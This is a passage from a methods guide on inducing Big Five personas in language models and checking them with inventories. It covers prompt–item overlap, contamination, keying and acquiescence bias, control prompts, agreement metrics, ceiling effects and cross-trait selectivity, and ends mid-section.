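A similarity of 0.58 means little by itself, because each embedding model has its own typical range. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, studied how embedding models screen machine-written personality items, and compared each item's similarity to its intended trait with its similarity to the strongest competitor. The same idea works for persona prompts:

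overlap = similarity to the prompt for the intended trait − highest similarity to a prompt for any other trait

In an invented example, "Am the life of the party" has a similarity of 0.58 to the extraversion prompt and 0.44 to the agreeableness prompt, its next closest match. The overlap is 0.14, so the item's wording indicates extraversion. If "Let things proceed at their own pace" has a similarity of 0.36 to the extraversion prompt and 0.39 to the conscientiousness prompt, the overlap is –0.03, so its wording does not indicate extraversion. A reverse-keyed item may be closer to the introversion prompt than to the extraversion prompt, so the researcher should calculate its similarity to both and keep the larger value.

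The result also depends on the embedding model. Brooks ran 32,000 items through five embedding models. For 35% of the items in one set and 26% in another, whether the intended target was the closest match depended on the model. For example, an item about acknowledging another person's superior skill was meant to express humility, but it was closest to humility in three models and to compassion in two. A persona study should therefore report overlap from at least two embedding models.

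The researcher can then check whether overlap explains the results by comparing how far ratings shift on items with high overlap and on the rest. An item's shift is its average rating under the high target level minus its average under the low one, with the sign reversed for reverse-keyed items. If the average shift is 3.8 points on high-overlap items and 3.6 on the rest, matching words contributed little. Shifts of 3.8 and 1.2 would suggest that they contributed a lot. Some of that gap may have another cause, because items that resemble trait adjectives may also express the trait most directly, and extraverted and introverted people may differ more on them too. Human data on the same items would show how large a gap to expect.

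### What models already know about inventories

A model can still recognise the inventory after shared words are removed. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four published inventories: the BFI, a questionnaire on human values, another on moral foundations, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

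Han and colleagues tested the models' memory for the items in two ways. The models did poorly when given an inventory's name and an item number and asked for the exact wording. On average, correcting an answer took nearly twice as many single-character edits as an item had characters, partly because models paraphrased or refused on copyright grounds. The models did better when the researchers hid an item's most informative word and asked for it. Their answers were right 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5's were right 79% of the time.

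The models did much better on questions about scoring. Given an item and a list of traits, they matched the two with an average F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means no wrong or missed matches. Han and colleagues also had the models state how many points each response option earns, which depends on whether the item is reverse-keyed. The average error was 0.33 points, with GPT-5 off by 0.02 and Llama 3.1 405B off by 1.67.

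Finally, Han and colleagues gave the models an item, the trait it measures and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible), and asked for the response that would earn that score. The average error was 0.44 points across the four inventories and 0.35 on the BFI. On a five-point scale, random answers would give an average error of 1.73, and always choosing the middle would give 1.33. Several models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, had an error of 0.00 on the BFI.

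Han and colleagues interpret these results as contamination, meaning that the inventories were in the models' training data. That is plausible, since the inventories are widely available, but most of the tasks can be done without having seen them. Anyone who reads "is talkative" next to a list of the Big Five will choose extraversion, even if they have never seen the BFI. The target-score task also named the trait, so it tested the ability to work out an answer as much as memory. Supplying the hidden word comes closest to a test of memory, and on that task the BFI's average of 36% was no higher than the 38% for the less contaminated moral foundations questionnaire. Newly written items in the same style would help separate memory from understanding, but the study covered only published inventories.

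For a persona study, it makes little difference which of the two is responsible, because either lets the model work out the requested answers.

### Why the scoring key is enough to produce any profile

On a five-point scale, a model that knows an item's trait and key can get any whole-number score *t* on it with a simple rule:

- if the item is positively keyed, answer *t*
- if the item is reverse-keyed, answer 6 − *t*

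For a target of 4 on the four Mini-IPIP6 extraversion items, the ratings would be 4, 4, 2 and 2. Reversal turns the 2s into 4s, so the average is 4. For a target of 3.5, the model can aim for a score of 4 on two items and 3 on the other two. Each item counts toward only one trait, so the rule works separately for each trait and can produce any combination of scores, such as high extraversion with low agreeableness and average openness.

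Two common safeguards do not help here. Reverse-keyed items catch a model that agrees with everything, but not one that can identify those items and reject them. A small spread in the counted values is also weak evidence of a stable personality, although Jiang and colleagues regard it as a sign of one. Their agreeableness persona had a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00, which is exactly what the rule produces for a target of 5.

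A model can follow the scoring rule without cheating or having seen a scoring key, because the persona prompt provides the target. "Extremely talkative" corresponds to the end of the scale, and a model that treats "Don't talk a lot" as false of a talkative person will rate that item 1, as the rule requires.

### Changing the prompt or the items

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the prompt until it shares no content words or roots with the test items. "Talkative" could become "gregarious", and "energetic" could become "lively". This rules out literal matching, and any drop from the original prompt's score shows roughly how much literal matching had contributed. The model can still match synonyms, which is hardly more difficult for it.

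Describing conduct instead of traits keeps more of the test out of the prompt. The prompt for an extraverted persona could read: "On Saturday I stayed at my neighbour's barbecue until everyone else had left, and on the way home I invited the taxi driver to my birthday." This contains no trait adjective for the model to match to a test item. If the model then agrees that it takes charge of groups, it has generalized from two incidents to a different situation. It may still be inferring what the researcher wants, but it can't do so by matching a trait word. The incidents need to differ from the test items, which takes particular care with the IPIP-NEO because its items also describe conduct.

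The disadvantage of describing conduct is that the description doesn't specify how strong the trait is. A researcher can't tell whether the barbecue example is a 7 or an 8 on extraversion, or be sure that it conveys the trait clearly. The researcher can ask people or a separate model to judge the text before using it. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) applies this kind of check to much longer texts. The study has a model turn a detailed personality profile into a first-person life story, then tests whether an independent model can recover the traits from the story.

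Li and colleagues prompted Llama 3 70B either with direct descriptions of a trait or with ten sample dialogues that expressed it. On the BFI, the average gap between high and low personas was 3.4 points with descriptions and 1.9 with dialogues. On a 120-item IPIP-NEO, the gaps were 3.5 and 1.4. The dialogues may have produced smaller gaps because they don't give away answers as descriptions do, or because ten dialogues are a weaker or less clear induction. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The smaller Llama 3 8B followed instructions so poorly after reading the dialogues that Li and colleagues left out its results.

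Another remedy is to reword the test items rather than the persona prompt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrote established items so that the trait or value they measure was less obvious. The models' answers to items on the same trait or value then became less consistent, which suggests that part of the usual consistency comes from recognising what the items have in common. But the rewritten items may also just be worse, so a researcher should check that people still answer them consistently before attributing the inconsistency to the model.

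Language models can help write such items. Brooks had two models generate Big Five items under two sets of instructions. The first set gave trait names and allowed them in the items. The second gave definitions and typical behaviours, and a filter rejected any item that used the forbidden trait terms. Items written under the second set were closer in meaning to descriptions of behaviour, while those written under the first were closer to trait labels. The instructions changed the wording, but no one had yet answered the items, so it was still unknown whether they measure the traits.

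A researcher can avoid fitting the prompt to the test by choosing the wording with one set of items and reporting scores only from another. This would have solved the problem with the keyword search of Jiang and colleagues. Two inventories can still share a vocabulary, so a stricter version holds out a whole facet of the trait. The IPIP-NEO divides extraversion into friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking and cheerfulness. The seven adjectives in the level 7 prompt all belong to the middle four, so friendliness and cheerfulness, which account for 20 of the 60 extraversion items, could serve as a held-out test of that prompt. If their scores rise as much as those of the other facets, the model has gone beyond the content of the adjectives, though perhaps only because it has learned that extraverted people tend to be cheerful.

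### Two control prompts

Even with a carefully worded persona, researchers need additional conditions to tell whether a different persona would also have moved the score and whether the model would have scored the same with no persona. All conditions should use the same items, rating scale and model settings.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Induced persona | "I'm extremely talkative, extremely bold and extremely energetic." |
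| Irrelevant persona | "I'm extremely tall, extremely short-sighted and extremely fond of mushroom ravioli." |
| Prediction without a persona | "How would an extremely talkative, bold and energetic person rate this statement?" |

The irrelevant persona has the same form as the real one but is unrelated to the trait. If it also raises extraversion, part of the original effect comes from role-playing in general. Repeating "extremely" might, for instance, push all ratings toward the ends of the scale. Serapio-García and colleagues came close to this condition in their validity study, where the model's only persona was a short biography, such as one about a blogger who keeps saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. The nine-level prompts also include these biographies, so the biography-only scores could serve as a baseline, although the biographies were not intended as a control. Some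 biographies may hint at a trait, but averaging over all 50 reduces that problem.

Personas built from questionnaire answers need a different control. Amidei and colleagues generated random sets of answers that kept the original proportion of yes and no for each question. Personas based on these answers show how a model responds to a profile whose answers lack the consistency of a real person's.

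In the prediction condition, the model predicts how a certain kind of person would answer, without playing that person. The researcher compares these ratings with those of the induced persona item by item, since two very different sets of ratings can have the same average. If they agree on nearly every item, the model could have produced the persona's ratings just from its knowledge of extraverted people. The inventory scores would then be no evidence of a disposition, though they would not disprove one. The target-score task of Han and colleagues also uses no persona, but the model is asked for the answer that earns a score, not the answer a certain kind of person would give.

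When an induction fails, comparing the persona's scores with the model's predictions for such a person can help to explain why. GPT-3.5 scored lower on neuroticism after Jiang and colleagues called it neurotic. If the same model had predicted high scores for a neurotic person, the label would have conveyed the trait without getting the model to take on the role. Low predictions would have meant that the label didn't convey the trait, and the researchers could have tried a fuller description.

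## Giving the inventory and scoring agreement with the target

After writing the persona prompt and its controls, the researcher has to decide how to present the items, how to turn the model's output into ratings, and how to calculate agreement with the target level. In small models, some of these decisions can change the ratings more than the choice of persona does.

### One item at a time or one long conversation

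A researcher can put each item in a fresh prompt or ask all of them in one conversation, where the model sees its earlier ratings, as a person filling in the inventory would. Serapio-García and colleagues used separate prompts so that item order could not affect the ratings. They also wanted to avoid putting 300 items in one long input, because models handle long inputs less reliably.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, measured how much question order affects a model's ratings within a conversation. They gave the BFI and the Short Dark Triad to open models of very different sizes in 250 random orders, asking one question at a time and keeping the earlier answers in view. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next words, to zero, so essentially only the order changed between runs. A model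 unaffected by order would have given each item the same rating every time. Ratings varied less in larger models than in smaller ones, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

That figure is for single items, and a trait score averages several. If eight items varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 (0.3 ÷ √8). Items in one conversation probably don't vary independently, since an unusual early answer can affect later ones. Even so, variation of this size is small compared with the shift of 3 points or more that a strong trait prompt can produce. It matters more when a study compares neighbouring levels or uses a weak induction.

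Tosato and colleagues also compared asking the questions in one conversation with asking each in a separate prompt. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made the ratings more variable in models under 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger models. Steadier ratings are not necessarily better evidence of a trait, because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context. Separate prompts are therefore the safer default for testing whether the persona alone produces consistent answers. A single conversation makes more sense for studying how a chatbot behaves over many turns.

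### Turning output into a rating

A researcher can have the model write its rating, or can read the probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings before it writes anything. With the second method, the researcher can score the answer as the most probable rating or as the average weighted by probability. For example, if a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.08, 0.12, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.30 (invented figures), the most probable rating is 5, but the weighted average is 3.6. Two studies could therefore report very different scores for the same output.

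Probabilities can also disagree with what the model would have written. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of this in *The Unsampled Truth*, but still use probabilities because doing so is common practice and shows how uncertain the model is. Serapio-García and colleagues likewise acknowledge that generated text might give a more realistic picture of a model's behaviour.

The two methods also differ in how they handle refusals. Probabilities always yield a rating, even if the model would have written that it has no personality. Generated text shows the refusal, and the researcher must decide how to count it. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if it contained one invalid answer. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) instead treats non-answers as a separate measurement. A persona study should at least report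 refusals separately for each target level. If a model refuses mainly when its prompt calls it cruel or dishonest, dropping the refusals leaves an average of its milder ratings.

Some models can also reason in writing before they answer. Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of this reasoning at a temperature of 0.6 in several model families, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Claude. Ratings of the same item generally varied more with reasoning, even though most of the models whose probabilities were available became more confident in each rating. They suggest that a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead it to different answers. Comparisons between personas should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed.

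### What to vary between repeats

Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero adds little information, because the model gives almost the same answer each time. Repeats are informative when they vary something that shouldn't affect the result. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the biography, and Tosato and colleagues used 100 paraphrases of each item as well as the 250 orders. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes a study by Huang and colleagues that combined changes in instructions, items, language, answer labels and order into 2,500 configurations.

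Schwager and colleagues compared the effects of such changes with the effect of the persona itself. They took five personas from a public dataset and prepared five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5, I to V or a to e). This gave 625 equivalent prompts for each combination of item and persona. Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad.

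Schwager and colleagues compared two sets of rating probabilities using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability along the scale that turns one set into the other. Moving all the probability from 4 to 5 gives a distance of 1, and moving half of it gives 0.5. On the BFI, the average distance between two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 across models. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

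They then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these supposedly irrelevant changes:

artifact share = variation from wording, instruction and symbols ÷ (variation from wording, instruction and symbols + variation from the persona)

The persona generally explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50% for some items. A small response to rewording was not always a good sign. Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to some changes, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process that part of the prompt.

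These results may overstate the problem for studies that use graded trait adjectives. The five personas described people in general terms, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain too little information about the Big Five to determine a model's answers. A prompt describing the model as "extremely talkative" would probably account for more of the variation. The study also included no large or proprietary models. Still, a researcher who uses a small model should cross every target level with at least two instructions and two sets of answer symbols, then report how much the scores differ.

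*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that a model's profile contains stable information about which model produced it, but that matching profiles to models works less well across languages than within one. It recommends treating language as an experimental condition. A persona that reaches its target in English may miss it in German, and the cause could be the prompt, the items or the model's command of German.

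The persona can change the spread of ratings as well as their average. Tosato and colleagues found that ratings varied more under a persona based on a clinical description of schizophrenia than under the ordinary assistant persona, and less under a Buddhist monk persona. If a study measures variability only when no persona is induced, its margin of error may be wrong for the induced personas.

### Nine levels in twelve models

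The single-trait experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on target levels. Each prompt set one Big Five trait to one of nine levels and did not mention the other four traits. Combining the five traits and nine levels with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts per model, and each model rated 300 IPIP-NEO items under every prompt, for a total of 675,000 ratings. The researchers used the same instruction and rating scale throughout because scores had held up across different versions of both in their earlier validity study.

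For each trait, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the target level and the score. This measure uses only the ranks of the levels and scores, so it shows whether higher levels go with higher scores, but not how much the scores rise. They also subtracted the median score at level 1 from the median at level 9. This difference can be at most 4 points, because scores range from 1 to 5.

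| Model | Rank correlation, extraversion | Median at level 1, extraversion | Median at level 9, extraversion | Average shift, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.96 | 1.67 | 4.12 | 2.01 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 1.15 | 4.70 | 3.02 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.97 | 1.07 | 4.98 | 3.67 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.98 | 1.15 | 4.72 | 3.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.85 | 1.32 | 3.87 | 1.55 |
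| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.95 | 1.20 | 4.60 | 2.73 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.07 | 4.72 | 3.14 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.94 | 1.16 | 4.40 | 2.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.91 | 1.38 | 4.43 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 1.05 | 4.64 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.90 | 3.54 |

In eleven of the twelve models, the rank correlation averaged at least 0.80 across the five traits. The exception was Llama 2-Chat 7B, which averaged 0.75 and reached only 0.56 on openness. This was a strict test, because each correlation used 450 individual scores rather than the nine medians, so differences between biographies could lower it.

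The shifts varied much more than the correlations. Mistral 7B Instruct reached a correlation of 0.80, but its "extremely extraverted" personas had a median score of 3.10, barely above the midpoint. The shifts also differed between traits within one model. GPT-4o mini had a rank correlation of 0.97 on openness, about the same as on extraversion, but its median openness at level 9 was only 3.38.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, although *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*). The newest, GPT-4o, has since had several generations of successors. Later work suggests that personas still change scores in newer models. Tosato and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025, found that a teacher persona raised scores on desirable traits and that clinical personas lowered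 them. Okada and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 synthetic personas that also had numerical targets, and the honest scores generally followed those targets. Neither study repeated the nine-level design, so their results don't show whether newer models separate neighbouring levels better than GPT-4o did.

### Three ways to calculate agreement

Rank correlation measures order, and the shift between extremes measures range. Mean absolute error is the average distance between score and target, in either direction. The table applies all three measures to invented scores for four models with targets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

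| Scores for targets 1 to 5 | Rank correlation | Shift between extremes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | undefined | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 5.0 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The first model has perfect rank correlation because every score is higher than the one before. But its scores cover only a tenth of the possible range, and its errors of 1.8, 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 1.8 average 1.08, only slightly less than the average error of the second model, which ignores the persona and always scores 3. A study that reported only the rank correlation would present the first model as a complete success.

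The last two models have the same mean error for different reasons. One scores a point too high until it reaches the top of the scale, which a researcher could largely correct by asking for lower levels. The other gets both extremes right but swaps levels 2 and 4. A study that tested only the highest and lowest levels would not reveal the swap, because the model's score shifts by 4 points between them, the largest shift possible.

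Mean absolute error needs a target on the same scale as the score, and verbal levels don't come with one. The simplest conversion spreads the nine levels evenly from 1 to 5:

target score = 1 + (level − 1) ÷ 2

Level 7 then corresponds to 4 and level 9 to 5, so GPT-4o mini's median openness at level 9 is 1.62 points below its target. Part of that error may come from the conversion. The phrase "extremely creative" doesn't imply a rating of 5 on every openness item, and people who describe themselves that way would disagree with some of those items. Mean error is easier to interpret when the persona has a numerical target from the start, such as a real person's scores.

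A good report gives all three measures for each trait, along with a plot of the scores at every level. Averages across traits can hide failures. Llama 2-Chat 7B's scores moved by 2.55 points on extraversion but by 0.53 on neuroticism, so its average shift of 1.55 describes neither trait well.

### Rules for admitting a model

Some researchers use agreement to decide which models to include in a larger experiment. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, the September 2026 study of simulated social networks, gave the IPIP-NEO-120 three times to every persona configuration in its main trait experiment before running any simulation. The rule, set in advance, required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between target and score. Correlations in the main experiment ranged from 0.89 for openness to 0.96 for neuroticism and averaged 0.93.

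The rule was too weak. One model's agreeableness scores put nine configurations in almost perfect order, with a correlation of 0.96, but its mean scores at the highest and lowest levels were only 0.71 points apart. Its simulated societies also hardly changed when their members' personalities did. The study then added a second condition, that the mean scores at the highest and lowest levels differ by at least one point. A model had to meet both conditions on every trait the experiment varied. The revised rule excluded two of the six models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B.

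*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* discloses that the second condition was added later and defends it because it uses only questionnaire scores, applies to every model, and agrees with behaviour in the simulations. The last argument is weaker than the others because it relies on the behaviour of the same model that prompted the condition. A new set of models would be a fairer test of whether a one-point shift predicts effects on behaviour.

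The combined rule would exclude two of the twelve models tested by Serapio-García and colleagues if applied to their medians. Mistral 7B Instruct would fail because none of its five shifts reaches one point. Llama 2-Chat 7B would fail on its openness correlation and its neuroticism shift. But the rule would admit the invented model that swaps levels 2 and 4, which has a rank correlation of exactly 0.60 and a shift of 4. Researchers who need the middle levels to be accurate would need a higher correlation threshold or a limit on mean error.

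An admission rule that keeps only models whose questionnaire scores respond to the persona also limits a study's conclusions to such models. The results can't show how often persona prompts work in general, so the study should also report the excluded models and their scores.

### When the model favours one end of the scale

A response style is a habit of using the rating scale in a certain way regardless of the items' content. The best known is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people.

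Reverse scoring cancels acquiescence only if a scale has equal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items. The extraversion scale of the BFI has five positively keyed and three reverse-keyed items. If a model rates every item one point higher, the score changes by

(5 × 1 − 3 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.25

even though the trait has not changed. The BFI's openness scale has eight positively keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, so the same habit would raise its score by 0.6.

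Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate trait from response style by comparing the two kinds of item before any reversal. If *P* is the average raw rating on positively keyed items and *R* the average raw rating on reverse-keyed items, then on a five-point scale:

- trait = 3 + (*P* − *R*) ÷ 2
- response bias = (*P* + *R*) ÷ 2 − 3

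Suppose a model without a persona has *P* = 3.4 and *R* = 2.8, and with an extraverted persona it has *P* = 4.6 and *R* = 3.6. Its score on the BFI's extraversion scale rises from about 3.33 to 3.78. But the trait estimate rises only from 3.3 to 3.5, while the response bias rises from 0.1 to 1.1. More than half of the persona's apparent effect comes from the model agreeing more with items regardless of their content.

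Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agree with positively keyed items tend to reject reverse-keyed ones, so *P* and *R* correlated negatively across people, at −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. Across models, they correlated positively, at 0.61 to 0.81. For example, models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also agreed more with "I keep my cool". The researchers calculated that response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

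The bias was weaker in proprietary models, but the profiles of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still changed substantially depending on which kind of item the researchers used. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split in yes-or-no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". A researcher therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

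Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state, without an induced persona. Their percentages describe differences between models, and bias may account for most of these differences partly because the models' default traits are so similar. A persona study compares different prompts within one model, and a strong prompt can create much larger trait differences than those between default models. Stable differences between models, like those in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, could reflect either traits or bias, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is stable within an inventory.

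The IPIP-NEO's nearly balanced keying lets readers check whether acquiescence could explain the nine-level results. Its neuroticism scale has 33 positively keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a model that went from rating every item 1 to rating every item 5 would raise its score by only 4 × (33 − 27) ÷ 60 = 0.4 points. Even Mistral 7B Instruct, which had the smallest average shift, moved by 0.69 on neuroticism, and Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.62. Agreeing with every item can't account for either result, although instruction following still can.

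Another response style is a preference for the ends of the scale, which a prompt full of "extremely" might encourage. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* checked for this by also asking its simulated people about a neutral, non-political topic. If strong wording produced strong answers regardless of topic, opinions on the neutral topic should have spread out as opinions on the political topics became more extreme. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no sign of this, with a correlation of −0.06 between neutral-topic spread and political extremity across 258 runs. In the replication model, Qwen2.5 14B, the two were strongly associated, and one of the study's measures failed to replicate. A persona study can include a similar check by adding a few items unrelated to the target trait.

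Balanced inventories are the simplest protection against acquiescence, and reporting *P* and *R* separately takes no extra work. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the order of the rating scale for half of the items, though nobody had tested this. Reversing it for all items did not help in their study.

### Ceiling effects and scores that do not move

A score can also stop changing because it has reached the end of the scale. The median conscientiousness score of Flan-PaLM 540B at level 9 was 5.00, so at least half of the 50 personas had the highest possible score. If a researcher strengthened the prompt or added a steering vector, those scores could not rise, and the stronger induction would seem to have no effect on them.

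Many models score near the top of the scale even without an induced trait. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models, in their default role as assistants, score higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, often outside the usual human range. If a model scores 4.6 on a 1-to-5 agreeableness scale, a "highly agreeable" persona can raise the score by only 0.4 points, while a disagreeable one can lower it by 3.6. A researcher who compares only the high persona with the default would wrongly conclude that agreeableness is hard to induce. Testing a disagreeable persona as well avoids this mistake.

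Ceilings also make scores look more stable than they are. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings that average 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, but for ratings that average 4.9 the maximum is about 0.62. Tosato and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the greater consistency of large models. The same happens at the bottom of the scale. In *Stable Personas* (2026), observer ratings of high-intensity personas fell between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, while ratings of low-intensity personas hardly changed because they had started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

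When a persona doesn't move the score at all, the researcher should first check the raw ratings. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item. A model that always answers 5 scores 3.2 on the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO under any persona, and that score looks unremarkable. If the ratings vary between items but not between target levels, the model may have ignored the persona, and the researcher can ask it to restate the description. If it does so correctly, a different instruction or set of answer symbols is worth trying before dropping the model, because both strongly affect small models. The report should include the versions that failed as well as the one that worked, because choosing a prompt for its effect on the score makes the later agreement between persona and score less surprising.

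## Checking that only the intended trait moved

Models tend to describe themselves in socially desirable terms, and a prompt full of admirable qualities may strengthen this tendency. A model prompted to be conscientious may score higher on conscientiousness for this reason alone. Its extraversion, agreeableness and openness scores would then rise too, and its neuroticism score would fall. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, an instruction to make a good impression had this effect on all nine models, although the personas stayed the same. A higher conscientiousness score is therefore weak evidence of an induced trait until the researcher has checked the other scales.

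### Building a grid of targets and scales

The check requires the full inventory, including the items unrelated to the target trait:

1. Write a high and a low persona for each trait, in the same format and of similar length.
2. Give every item of the inventory under every persona.
3. For each scale, subtract the average score under the low persona from the average under the high one.
4. Enter the results in a grid, with the targets in rows and the scales in columns.

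The grid below shows invented shifts in three traits, each scored from 1 to 5. The last row is a control in which one prompt asks the model to make a good impression, the other asks it to make a bad one, and neither mentions a trait.

| Target of the prompt | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +3.2 | +0.4 | –0.6 | 6.4 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.0 | +2.4 | –1.4 | 2.0 |
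| Neuroticism | –0.8 | –1.2 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| Good impression | +0.9 | +1.3 | –1.3 | none |

The selectivity ratio compares the shift in the target trait with the average shift in the others, ignoring signs:

selectivity ratio = size of on-target shift ÷ average size of off-target shifts

For conscientiousness, the target shift divided by the average size of the off-target shifts is 2.4 ÷ ((1.0 + 1.4) ÷ 2) = 2.0. Averaging the off-target shifts with their signs, +1.0 and –1.4, would give –0.2, and a persona that moved every trait would look highly selective.

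The conscientiousness result is weak. In the control row, asking for a good impression raised conscientiousness by 1.3 points without naming the trait, and the conscientious persona added only about 1.1 points to that. The control prompt also moved extraversion and neuroticism almost as far as the persona did. The extraversion result is much stronger, with a shift of 3.2 compared with 0.9 in the control row.

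A high ratio can also mislead. An on-target shift of 0.6 with an average off-target shift of 0.05 gives a ratio of 12, although the induction barely worked, so a study should always report the shifts themselves. Random variation lowers the ratio, because scores on the other traits differ a little between runs even if the persona has no effect on them, and the average size of those differences is above zero. The researcher can estimate this noise by splitting the runs of one persona into two halves and calculating the shift between them.

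Ceiling effects can also hide off-target shifts. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that unsteered models already score near the top of the scale on openness, so a persona could increase openness without visibly changing the score. Researchers should therefore record the default score too, since nearly all of the shift between high and low personas may come from the low one.

### What single-trait prompts did to the other traits

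Serapio-García and colleagues presented the results of their nine-level experiment in a similar grid, with a plot of score distributions in each cell instead of a number. For Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a version of the mid-sized Flan-PaLM trained with a different balance of data and model size, median openness stayed near 3.00 when the prompts targeted any of the other four traits. Prompts that targeted openness moved its median from 1.47 to 4.22, so the scale was able to respond. Extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable when other traits were targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism fluctuated the most, but less than when they were the targets.

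These results count against a general desirability effect, which should have moved openness too. They are weaker evidence that the model had a stable level of openness. A model with no information about its openness could score 3.00, the midpoint of the scale, by rating most items "neither accurate nor inaccurate".

### Setting all five traits at once

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set each of the five traits to either "extremely high" or "extremely low" in the same prompt. They combined the 32 possible profiles with the 50 biographies to make 1,600 prompts per model. For each trait, they compared the median score of the 800 prompts that set it high with that of the 800 that set it low. Both groups contain the same mix of levels on the other four traits.

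Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness had ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only trait in the prompt. With all five traits set together, the range shrank to 2.88–3.52. Larger models lost range too:

| Model | Average shift, one trait set | Average shift, all five set | Agreeableness shift, one trait set | Agreeableness shift, all five set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.64 |
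| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 | 3.05 | 2.25 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 3.46 | 2.49 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 | 3.04 | 1.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 2.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 3.10 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 3.59 | 2.44 |

Extraversion was least affected when prompts set other traits as well. In GPT-4o mini, it shifted by 3.42 points, compared with 3.59 when set alone, while the agreeableness shift fell by about half. In Llama 2-Chat 13B, prompts for extremely low neuroticism produced a median neuroticism score of 1.70 when they set only that trait, but 3.79, well above the midpoint, when they also set the other traits to extremes. Prompts for high neuroticism still produced higher scores than prompts for low neuroticism.

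Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the differences between models to size because, they argue, larger models can attend to more pieces of social information at once. This may be right, but the prompts also differed in content. Some of the 32 profiles combine traits that often go together in people, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism, and others combine traits that seldom do. If prompt length causes the loss of range, both kinds of profile should lose about the same amount, but if the traits interfere with one another, the unusual profiles should lose more. The 1,600 prompts cover every combination, so the same data could test this.

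The experiment is also relevant to simulating people with complete personalities, which requires setting several traits together. A model that passes a single-trait test may not be able to do this.

### A persona that moved another trait more than its own

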